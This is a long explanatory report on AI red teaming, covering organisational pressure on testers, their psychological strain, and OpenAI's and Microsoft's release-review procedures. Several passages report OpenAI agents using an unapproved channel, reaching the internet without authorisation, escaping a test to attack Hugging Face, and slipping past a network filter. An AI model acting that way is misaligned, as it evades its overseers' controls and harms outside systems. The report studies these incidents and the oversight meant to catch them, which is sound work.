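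The argument is still used in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) relies on it when discussing systems that detect network intrusions, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) concedes that the argument may apply to its own attack. However, the 2022 paper is dated as a guide to current AI products. An attacker can now try to manipulate a language model with plain sentences, and a software agent can spend days searching for a weakness with little human effort, so effort limits criminals less as agents do more of the work.

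### Who decides what counts as harm

After chatbots reached the public, the argument went beyond which attacks deserved attention. Microsoft's AI Red Team now treats security and safety as one task, and Pete Bryan told CSO Online that AI red teaming has a "much broader scope" than conventional red teaming. Agents are a good reason to combine the two. An agent that handles refunds might pay a thief who tricks it, or wrongly refuse a customer who is owed money. The first is a security failure and the second a safety failure, but one team can look for both in the same product and report them to the same engineers.

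Bryan has also predicted that people will eventually stop distinguishing red teaming that uses AI as a tool from the ordinary kind, because "that just is the red teaming". According to the article, testing AI systems themselves will remain a distinct challenge.

Some criticism of this approach comes from inside Microsoft. Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues, all then at Microsoft Research, write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that companies and regulators quickly made red teaming the main way to test models, although far too little is known about the work. By "sociotechnical" they mean that people and institutions shape the results along with the technology. They want social scientists and computer scientists to study red teaming together. Singh and colleagues ask more directly who defines a model's problematic behaviour and whose interests the testing protects.

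Security specialists can usually rely on someone else's rules to identify a failure. If a stranger reads a private file, the owner's permissions show that something went wrong. Judging an assistant's answer can be harder. If a grieving user asks a painful question and the assistant replies only with a helpline number, one psychologist might call the answer responsible and another might call it cold. A red team can measure how often the assistant gives that answer, but it can't decide from the measurement alone whether to report a failure.

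Security specialists could reply that they make such judgements too. Martin told Microsoft Research that an organisation cannot defend everything and needs a "hierarchy of harm", in which it might rank a stolen customer list above a day without service. This weakens any claim that security is purely technical. But the losses a company ranks this way are mostly its own, whereas deciding how its chatbot should talk to grieving people means making a choice on their behalf. Singh and colleagues found that public red-teaming events let people test finished systems but gave them no direct say in systems still under development.

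Microsoft has responded by hiring psychologists and linguists and writing guidelines with outside experts. This improves the judgements but does not settle whose values should prevail when the experts disagree. The red team has also worked with the company's critics. Siva Kumar wrote the paper by Zhang and colleagues with three of the four people who wrote the Microsoft Research essay.

Another objection is that it is unclear what a company means when it says it has red-teamed a model. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent cases and a large body of research to see what the practice involved. They concluded that claims that red teaming can handle every risk "verge on security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. They acknowledge that companies may do the work well in private, and offer a list of questions to make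 future exercises more precise.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the related criticism that a method once meant to challenge an organisation's thinking has shrunk to a search for flaws in models. It calls for red teams to examine the whole process of developing a system. Two of its three authors belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which also co-produced the study by Singh and colleagues, so the two works are not fully independent.

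Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether AI red teaming works. They respond with Microsoft's categories for threat models, eight lessons and five case studies. These are specific enough to answer the charge that red teaming is vague, at least at Microsoft. But the team chose the examples itself, so they cannot show how many failures it missed.

Westerhoff's description of her team may be a better reply because it claims less. She said the red team is not the "full workup", which she assigns to systematic measurement. On this view, a clean report means that skilled people tried for a limited time to break the product and failed. That is useful to an executive deciding whether to launch, provided nobody presents it to customers or regulators as proof that the product is safe.

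### What OpenAI's incident leaders did not know

Singh and colleagues also argue that red teams should look for organisational gaps, as red teams in other fields often do. They cite studies of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that examined how routine practices contribute to disasters. OpenAI discovered such a gap after the break-in at Hugging Face.

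In late May 2026, an internal team saw an OpenAI agent communicating through an unapproved channel, as well as cases of unauthorized internet access. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed login credentials and later rebuilt the service, and the company resumed its tests. OpenAI says the significance of the May activity was "not apparent to the leaders" handling the July incident.

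These repairs were reasonable for faulty software, but the models still tended to look for ways around their limits, and they found new ones within days. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. Three days later, nearly eight weeks after the first observation, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

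OpenAI's statement does not establish that model researchers failed to warn the security staff. It does not name the team that noticed the activity in May, so that team could have come from either profession. It also does not say whether the team reported what it saw, or to whom.

The two professions' different habits may still have contributed. Models have long found unintended shortcuts to a higher score, so a researcher may treat another one as a fault in training. A security specialist would be more likely to treat unauthorised internet access as an intrusion. The people handling the July incident had a broken service and some software weaknesses they knew how to fix. Someone who knew what had happened in both May and July would have had more reason to suspect that the models would try again.

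OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or allow it to restart. Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also says its existing monitoring system, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. But in May, people had noticed the activity without that system. The new alerts will not help with an observation like theirs unless the observer knows whom to tell and the listener understands why it matters.

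## Pressure on red teams from their own colleagues

A manager can understand a red team's warning and still not want to hear it, especially in the week before a launch. Red teamers seldom talk about this in public, because many have signed non-disclosure agreements and would be complaining about people they still work with. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) includes some of these accounts, drawn from interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers.

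The researchers, from Syracuse University in the United States, found their first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recommend others. They excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories, where failures led to substandard cloth but didn't harm users. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Of these 15 participants, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, two worked for firms that test other organisations' systems, two had worked on government projects, and five were university researchers.

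Two coders labelled passages in the transcripts with short descriptions, called codes, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They grouped the resulting 266 codes into 31 categories, partly by whether a passage concerned a person, an organisation or a technology. The researchers identified three patterns in these codes, which they call organisational resistance, organisational "mediocracy" (settling for the minimum) and organisational inertia. Interviews with 17 people can reveal what kinds of pressure exist, but the sample is too small to establish how common each kind is.

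### "They want the blue team to win"

Eleven participants said testing began after the software had been built, and four mentioned testing just before release. By then, a finding that casts doubt on the basic design means expensive rework and a late launch. One contractor said his boss implied at the start that the testers should not be too harsh on the blue team, and by the fifth day was hinting that they should let it win to avoid trouble later.

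Another contractor tested weather-forecasting software. His team got the system to invent weather disasters with entertaining details, and managers thought the material might help promote the product on social media. But the team also found a back door that let them pause the sensors connected to the AI. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defenders, known as the blue team, couldn't fix it. The managers, who the contractor said "want the blue team to win," ordered the attacks to stop.

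The managers had welcomed a finding they could use but rejected one that might have forced them to rebuild the system. If that reaction is typical, managers resist the most serious findings most, and testers who want to avoid conflict will report minor ones instead.

Some friction is probably healthy. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said it was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The early results fell short of what Apple required for its App Store, which put everyone under pressure. Because Apple had set the requirement, the director could not solve the problem by asking the testers to be gentler.

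Red teams were also usually smaller than the blue teams they faced, and their members were often junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers attacked a system defended by seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Interns who hope for a permanent job have good reason not to embarrass a senior engineer, regardless of their formal instructions.

Automation might help a small red team make up for its size. The contractor whose boss wanted the blue team to win had used ChatGPT to rewrite misinformation into many convincing variants, and he said his red team then began to lead the exercises. Few others had managed anything similar. Eleven of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. This finding may soon be out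 of date because the tools are improving.

### The second least compliant company

Even a company that accepts its red team's findings may ask for very little testing. One participant worked on a social media platform's AI that commented on users' posts. His team of four divided up a list of forbidden keywords and discussed only the words on it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He and his colleagues wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

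A list of forbidden words is clear, and a red team can rerun the same test after every update. But a chatbot that told a diabetic to stop taking insulin would pass, because that advice contains no forbidden word. The list becomes a problem when checking for those words is all the red team does.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer put its shareholders first and did no more than it had to, because safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. It would not be the least compliant company, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". If regulators punish only the worst offender, any other company can avoid punishment by being slightly better than that one, however bad it is.

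Some people in the study did more than the minimum. At a company building an AI therapist, a human counsellor stepped in when a user helping with the tests showed signs of distress. The engineer who described this called it a duty to people who were doing the company a favour.

### Attacks along familiar paths

Ren and colleagues' third pattern, inertia, occurs when a red team finds little because it looks in the wrong places. A university researcher told them that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults that arise from that training. He said they then fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative.

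The outside expert who tested the government chatbot had the opposite experience. His manager told the testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already published online, because the engineers would have fixed those. This assumption was risky because similar attacks can still work after a fix. In both cases, the defenders' beliefs about their defences determined what the red team tried.

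Consulting experts instead of users can also narrow a test. Psychologists advised the AI therapy company on its product, and their questionnaires were sound. But users were often confused or annoyed when an AI sent them the questions, so the company had to shorten the questionnaires. Few of the red teamers used any research on users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers were as vague as "the teenagers" or "only consumers".

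### How far the interviews can be trusted

The study's most striking evidence comes from only a few of the 17 participants. The two contractors described the strongest cases of resistance, and one of them also described the six juniors facing seventeen seniors. A contractor's boss has to keep the client happy, so the hint to let the blue team win may reflect outsourcing more than life on a permanent red team. The evidence on inertia comes mainly from a university researcher and an outside expert, neither of whom belonged to a company's red team.

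More than half the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and their average age was 26. Some had recommended others for the study, which may have brought in friends with similar complaints. The study also presents these disputes from the testers' side, and the boss who wanted the blue team to win might have described them differently.

The interviews are not evidence about Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The e-commerce engineer said that Microsoft could emphasise security because it already led the market, but she was judging from outside the company.

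Researchers have found it hard to interview people at companies about red teaming. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) invited 76 people who had made or used collections of red-teaming prompts. Three of the 16 from industry agreed to take part, compared with 19 of the other 60. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that companies often do this work in confidential settings, where researchers have few chances to observe it.

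### What responsible-AI staff reported

The closest evidence on large Western companies concerns responsible AI work, a job related to red teaming. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. They withhold the employers' names but write about Silicon Valley and "Big Tech". They contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. One of the four authors worked at Google.

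Several of the Chinese findings recur. Product teams often waited until they had trained a model to consult the responsible-AI staff, then had to scramble to make changes before releasing it. Product managers controlled the time and money for repairs and resisted advice that would delay a launch. One former employee said no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of somebody's product.

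When responsible-AI staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, some engineers asked whether they had to score 80 per cent or 85. This was a milder form of settling for the minimum. The question is natural for someone with a deadline, but an engineer who gets a target may stop improving the model once it reaches that score.

The staff had no authority over launches, so they relied on tact. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Another employee found out who had influence on a team before he presented his results. Working relationships take months to build, and companies often broke them up by reorganising. One intern had three bosses in three months. Red teams also depend on colleagues' goodwill, so reorganisations probably hurt them in a similar way, though Ren and colleagues do not examine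 this.

The responsible-AI staff met less open hostility than the Chinese contractors. Most found product teams agreeable, and one said that nobody was antagonistic and people were just in a hurry. Ali and colleagues report no equivalent of the order to let the blue team win. However, when they asked ten product managers at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams, six replied, and only one of them knew of such a team at their own company.

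In both studies, the people with the least power bore much of the burden. Ren and colleagues describe juniors and interns facing senior engineers. In Ali and colleagues' interviews, employees from groups that suffer discrimination often felt the strongest duty to speak up and took the greatest career risk by doing so. The agreement is useful, but Ren and colleagues cite the earlier paper by Ali and colleagues, so they knew what to look for.

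### The strain of writing harmful prompts

Red teamers face strain from the work itself as well as from colleagues. A tester who wants to know whether a model will write racist propaganda has to ask for it, often convincingly. *AURA* (2024) reports one red teamer's account of reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people wrote there, then bringing the language back to the team. The study surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or generate harmful content, including nine red teamers, and interviewed 22, seven of whom did red teaming.

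Participants reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing or witnessing something that violates a person's own beliefs. The better they were at getting a model to produce something vile, the worse they could feel about themselves. On average, though, participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, while most participants overall spent 30 to 40. But nine red teamers are too few to show whether their job is easier or harder on people than moderation.

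*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming carries a distinct risk because the tester helps to create the material. A moderator reads a cruel message that someone else wrote, but a red teamer has to play the person who would write it. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real, and some stress even when they communicated with her only by text. This makes it plausible that role-play with a chatbot could harm red teamers, although they are not usually asked to hurt a character who seems to suffer.

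A South Korean experiment measured the short-term effect directly. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice, and rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers expressed the result as an effect size:

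d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

The standard deviation measures how much the changes varied from person to person. For distress, d was 1.08, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. Participants also came away thinking that others saw their group less favorably, but their own self-esteem did not measurably change. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or shame. Yet 14 wanted more time, and some felt proud to be protecting other people. None of the participants tested AI for a living, and one session can't show how months of such work would affect them.

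Companies may divide this work unequally between men and women. The e-commerce engineer told Ren and colleagues that most of her red team had been men when she joined. A male colleague resigned, saying that looking at AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life, and a manager agreed that the work could harm men's health. Instead of reducing the harm, managers gradually gave all the work to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. Her account concerns a single company, and she was one of only two women in the study, so it does not establish a pattern across the industry.

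Red teamers at large American developers have shown strain in public at least once. Pendse and colleagues report that four of Meta's red teamers asked the audience at the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention to "be kind to your red teams!" because red teamers deal with some of humanity's worst subjects. By contrast, the crowdworkers who tested Anthropic's early models generally felt positive about the task. Gillespie and colleagues note that these workers could choose how much to do, and that Anthropic had consulted specialists in online safety about how to protect them.

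### Remedies borrowed from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues look for ways to protect red teamers in professions that face similar strain. Actors who play disturbing characters use "de-roling", a routine for stepping out of the character, and then discuss the experience with others. A red teamer could use a separate computer account for attacks, log out of it after each session and talk to a colleague about how it felt. Social workers suffer less if managers vary their cases, so a red-team leader could avoid assigning the same person to work on child abuse or suicide every week.

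They also suggest that companies appoint someone who knows the work to notice when a tester is struggling, as some newsrooms do for journalists who cover wars. Companies could pay former moderators to provide peer support. Companies could also tell testers which safeguards resulted from their findings, since moderators felt better about their work when they knew it had helped someone.

Counselling may do less than companies hope. Pendse and colleagues cite a study of content moderators in which those who talked to colleagues or had mental health services available were less distressed, but using the services made no significant difference. Counselling may still help, because the people who seek it may be the most distressed to begin with. Some moderators also feared that a counsellor would report them to their employer or be traumatised by what they described. Pendse and colleagues therefore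 want the support to be confidential and clearly separate from the company.

Nobody has shown that these measures work for red teamers. The paper proposes them by analogy, and the Korean experiment can't show whether they work, because participants completed the final questionnaire before the breathing exercise and debriefing, and there was no comparison group. Many companies may not offer even these measures. "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health," the contractor who tested the weather software told Ren and colleagues. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who included the heads of red teaming at Microsoft and OpenAI, were still asking how organisations could build such safeguards.

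Some protections could also make the tests worse. A red teamer interviewed for *AURA* liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this". But a prepared list contains only attacks that somebody has already imagined. A team could use lists for routine tests and invent new attacks in shorter sessions, which would limit the strain and still let it look for new failures.

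### Joining early without thinking alike

Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers throughout development, much as Microsoft wants its engineers to question a design before they write code. Early objections are easier to act on, and people take criticism of their work better before they have spent a year on it. A responsible-AI worker whom Ali and colleagues call Gabriel in their study said early contact would remove most of the anger his advice caused.

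A red teamer who advised on the design may have helped choose its safeguards. A year later she knows why everyone considers them sufficient, and she may agree. To attack them, she has to doubt her own advice and embarrass people she has worked with for months. Ren and colleagues' evidence on inertia therefore counts against their main proposal, unless someone else does the later testing.

Inside knowledge helps a tester find weak points quickly, but testers who share the same knowledge and habits tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and an inside team finds 70 of them. A second team that thinks the same way will mostly find the same 70. A team of outsiders might find only 40, but if its choices were independent of the first team's, about 12 of the 40 would be new, which is more than the second team would add.

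Shared training can narrow a red team's tests, just as friendship with the developers can, so distance from the developers does not guarantee variety. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 concentrated on attacks that used a single message, although real users hold conversations. Most were academics who did not answer to a product manager. All had a background in computer science, and most saw red teaming as a search through possible prompts for ones that worked.

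The most promising arrangement is to have one red teamer advise the product group from the start and others, who had no part in the design, attack the product before release. A central team that serves many products could do this by rotating its staff. A smaller company could hire outsiders, but they might come under the same pressure as the Chinese contractors if the manager who pays them is also responsible for the product. One contractor's firm recruited unusually aggressive users to work among its professional testers, which is another way to bring in people who don't know what the defenders expect.

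Some organisations are moving red and blue teams closer together. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes "violet teaming", which combines the red team's search for faults with the blue team's work on solutions, and presents it as more effective. Several participants in Ren and colleagues' study worked this way, attacking a system and then proposing repairs. This should speed up repairs, but it also gives testers a reason to prefer faults they know how to fix.

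None of these studies compares one arrangement with another. The best evidence for early involvement is testimony from people like Gabriel, who say it eases tension, and the evidence that closeness narrows testing is also testimony. A company with many similar products could learn more by randomly choosing which ones get testers early and which get them late, then comparing the cost of repairs. It would also have to count the serious failures discovered after release, because testers who think like the developers might find few problems before launch even if the product is unsafe.

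## Who can delay a release

A red team can rarely stop a launch by itself. It might report that a new model can break into a hospital's computers, but an executive decides whether the company will sell the model. Microsoft and OpenAI have set up formal procedures for such decisions. Most of the public evidence on how well these procedures work under pressure concerns OpenAI, because its current and former employees have talked to journalists and testified in court.

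### From a finding to a decision

OpenAI's procedure begins with a severity threshold. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, reduced the company's danger levels to two. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, for example by making a familiar cyberattack much easier. It has "Critical" capability if it could create a new way of causing severe harm.

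Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, so a Critical finding can stop the training as well as the launch. A finding then passes through these stages:

| Stage | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff who measure dangerous abilities | Report that a model has reached a threshold |
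| Advice | Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments | Recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards |
| Decision | OpenAI's senior management | Accept or reject the advice |
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Review the decision and delay a release |

Suppose testers find that a model gives a novice real help with growing a dangerous virus. They report that the model has reached the High level, and the developers propose a filter that blocks such requests. The advisory group might accept the filter, ask the red team to attack it first, or ask for a better one. If senior managers reject the group's advice, only the board can overrule them.

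The advisers are not very independent of those managers. When OpenAI created the group in December 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive, appointed its members to one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An adviser who wants another term has some reason not to disappoint him. Altman also sat on the board's safety committee at first, but he left in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) wrote that Kolter might have one of the most important roles in the technology industry.

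OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that the committee oversees major model releases, but the committee can act only on what it knows. A tester who loses an argument with senior managers needs the committee to hear about the disagreement before the launch. If the managers also decide what the committee hears, its power to delay a release may have little effect.

Many failures that red teams find would never reach this procedure. A chatbot that upsets grieving users, or an image generator that draws every secretary as a woman, is unlikely to cross a threshold for severe harm, however well the testers document the fault. The product team handles those findings while also trying to meet a launch date.

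The procedure began as a voluntary promise, but part of it now has a legal counterpart. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

Under an older arrangement, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for models they both used. If a model's abilities crossed an agreed threshold, the board reviewed it before its first release or before either company put it into a product. Microsoft says the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and applied them to GPT-4. The review included trying to discover what the model could do. In principle, it combined OpenAI's knowledge of the model with Microsoft's knowledge of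 the product. But the board could not review a model if either company started using it without telling the board.

### The Bing trial in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 New York Times article that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

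Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, unless the companies renamed or reorganised the board in the meantime.

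Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but later evidence supports him. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it.

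A month earlier, the New Yorker had reported that an OpenAI employee took aside Tasha McCauley, then a board member, and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, according to the passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

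Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Microsoft seems to have changed its position. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* states that Microsoft confirmed the GPT-4 test after the New Yorker article appeared. But the Indian news site doesn't quote a statement from Microsoft, so Campbell's sworn testimony is better evidence.

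Shaw may have confused two trials. Microsoft told reporters in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. Some of the strange behaviour users reported may have come from those models. Still, Microsoft probably showed an early version of GPT-4 to people in India before the board had reviewed it.

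Campbell said OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents" while the stakes were still fairly low, though she did not claim that the model was very dangerous. A company that skips a review because it considers a model safe is assuming what the review was meant to determine.

The dispute also shows that whether a trial needs approval can depend on how "release" is defined. An engineer might regard a small trial in one country as testing that comes before any review, but a person in Delhi who receives a hostile answer from it is already using the product. A safety board therefore has to specify how many outside users a trial may have before it needs approval, and the safest rule is to require approval before anyone outside the company takes part.

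OpenAI had less influence over Bing's wider launch than its role as supplier might suggest. Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI advised Microsoft not to put the unreleased model into its search engine too quickly; Microsoft went ahead anyway.

### What the directors knew

McCauley testified that the board had little confidence in the information it received from Altman. The journalist Ronan Farrow gave one alleged example in posts reported by IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. In late 2022, according to Farrow, Altman told the directors that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones.

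At the trial, Musk's lawyer similarly alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was giving his opinion on the assumption that the allegations were true, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

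Musk had founded and owned xAI, a competing company, and wanted to undo OpenAI's conversion into a business, so his lawyers looked for witnesses who would criticise OpenAI's safety record. Campbell also helped OpenAI's case when she agreed under cross-examination that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than xAI's.

If Farrow's account is right, Toner discovered the problem because she asked for records. A director who hears only that "safety has approved it" can't know whether the advisory group approved the whole model, approved it on conditions, or never saw it. Sending a signed recommendation from the group to the board and the chief executive at the same time would remove that doubt with almost no extra work.

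### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big opportunity to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three anonymous people familiar with the launch told the Washington Post, in an investigation published that July, that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said.

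OpenAI agreed with much of this description. A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the team had completed the evaluations in a week. He called the schedule "squeezed" but long enough for the tests. Fortune (2024), citing its own sources, gives nine days. The sources may have counted from different starting points, and two more days would not change the argument much.

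To prepare for the rush, OpenAI's team rehearsed the tests a few weeks before launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some of the model's multimedia features for more safety work. She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future.

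The most useful precaution was a fallback plan. In April the representative had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made it easier to reject the new version, because a tester with a serious finding would be asking hundreds of colleagues to launch something slightly worse rather than cancel the launch.

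The plan could not give the advisers more time. If a worrying result had arrived on the sixth day, they would have had a day or so to decide whether it was real, and no time to have anyone repeat the test. People in that position tend to look for reasons why a result doesn't matter. Employees told the Post that they expected GPT-4o to pass, which may be why the company accepted the schedule. The accounts show that a team can carry out every required test and still leave the advisory group with little choice, though none claims that the tests missed a catastrophic ability.

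### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the new o3 model. People involved said that their work had become less thorough and that they lacked resources. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

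Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also credited automated tests with saving time, which is plausible for some of the work. Fifteen people who each write 20 hostile prompts a day would produce 39,000 in 130 working days, or about six months, and a program could send that many to a model in an afternoon.

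GPT-4's six months were an unusually long baseline for comparison with later testing, because OpenAI spent part of that time making the model safer, not just testing it. For later tests, the company could also reuse prompts and scoring tools from earlier models.

Expert testers still need time to notice something odd, form a theory about it and try an attack that nobody planned. A short schedule therefore favours existing tests.

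OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Extra training on biology can bring out an ability that the ordinary model seems to lack, so the results show what a determined group might achieve if it obtained the model. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done these tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave a result for a specially trained GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

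OpenAI answered that no common standard required such training and that it described its methods openly. Days after the article appeared, OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but said the company had quietly dropped its earlier promise to run these tests. If he is right, the revision brought OpenAI's rules closer to its practice.

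The newspaper also reported that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before the end of training, and released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It may be right in most cases, but it could test this by running a sample of the most important attacks on both versions and publishing the difference.

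### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models after its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The attack immediately raised the question of whether the company's own rules required it to stop. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model that was Critical in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

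Several outside experts thought the models had met the definition, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked publicly whether OpenAI disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also thought a plain reading supported it, but he saw room for argument because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents may not have found any of the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer directly, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and oversight from the board's safety committee.

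The Midas Project had already argued with OpenAI about such wording in February. It said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when the cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not shown. OpenAI wrote the rule, measured the model and interpreted the rule itself, and an outside body can criticise any of these steps but cannot reverse them.

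OpenAI's public position changed two weeks after Calvin asked his question. These were the main stops and restarts:

- **7 August:** OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters.
- **18 August:** The company said it had paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.
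- **26 August:** OpenAI was still delaying Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **1 to 3 September:** OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and began a limited release, with stricter limits on its cyber abilities.
- **By 25 September:** The company paused nearly all training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India linked this to an agent that had slipped past a network filter during training on 20 September.
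- **28 September:** Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

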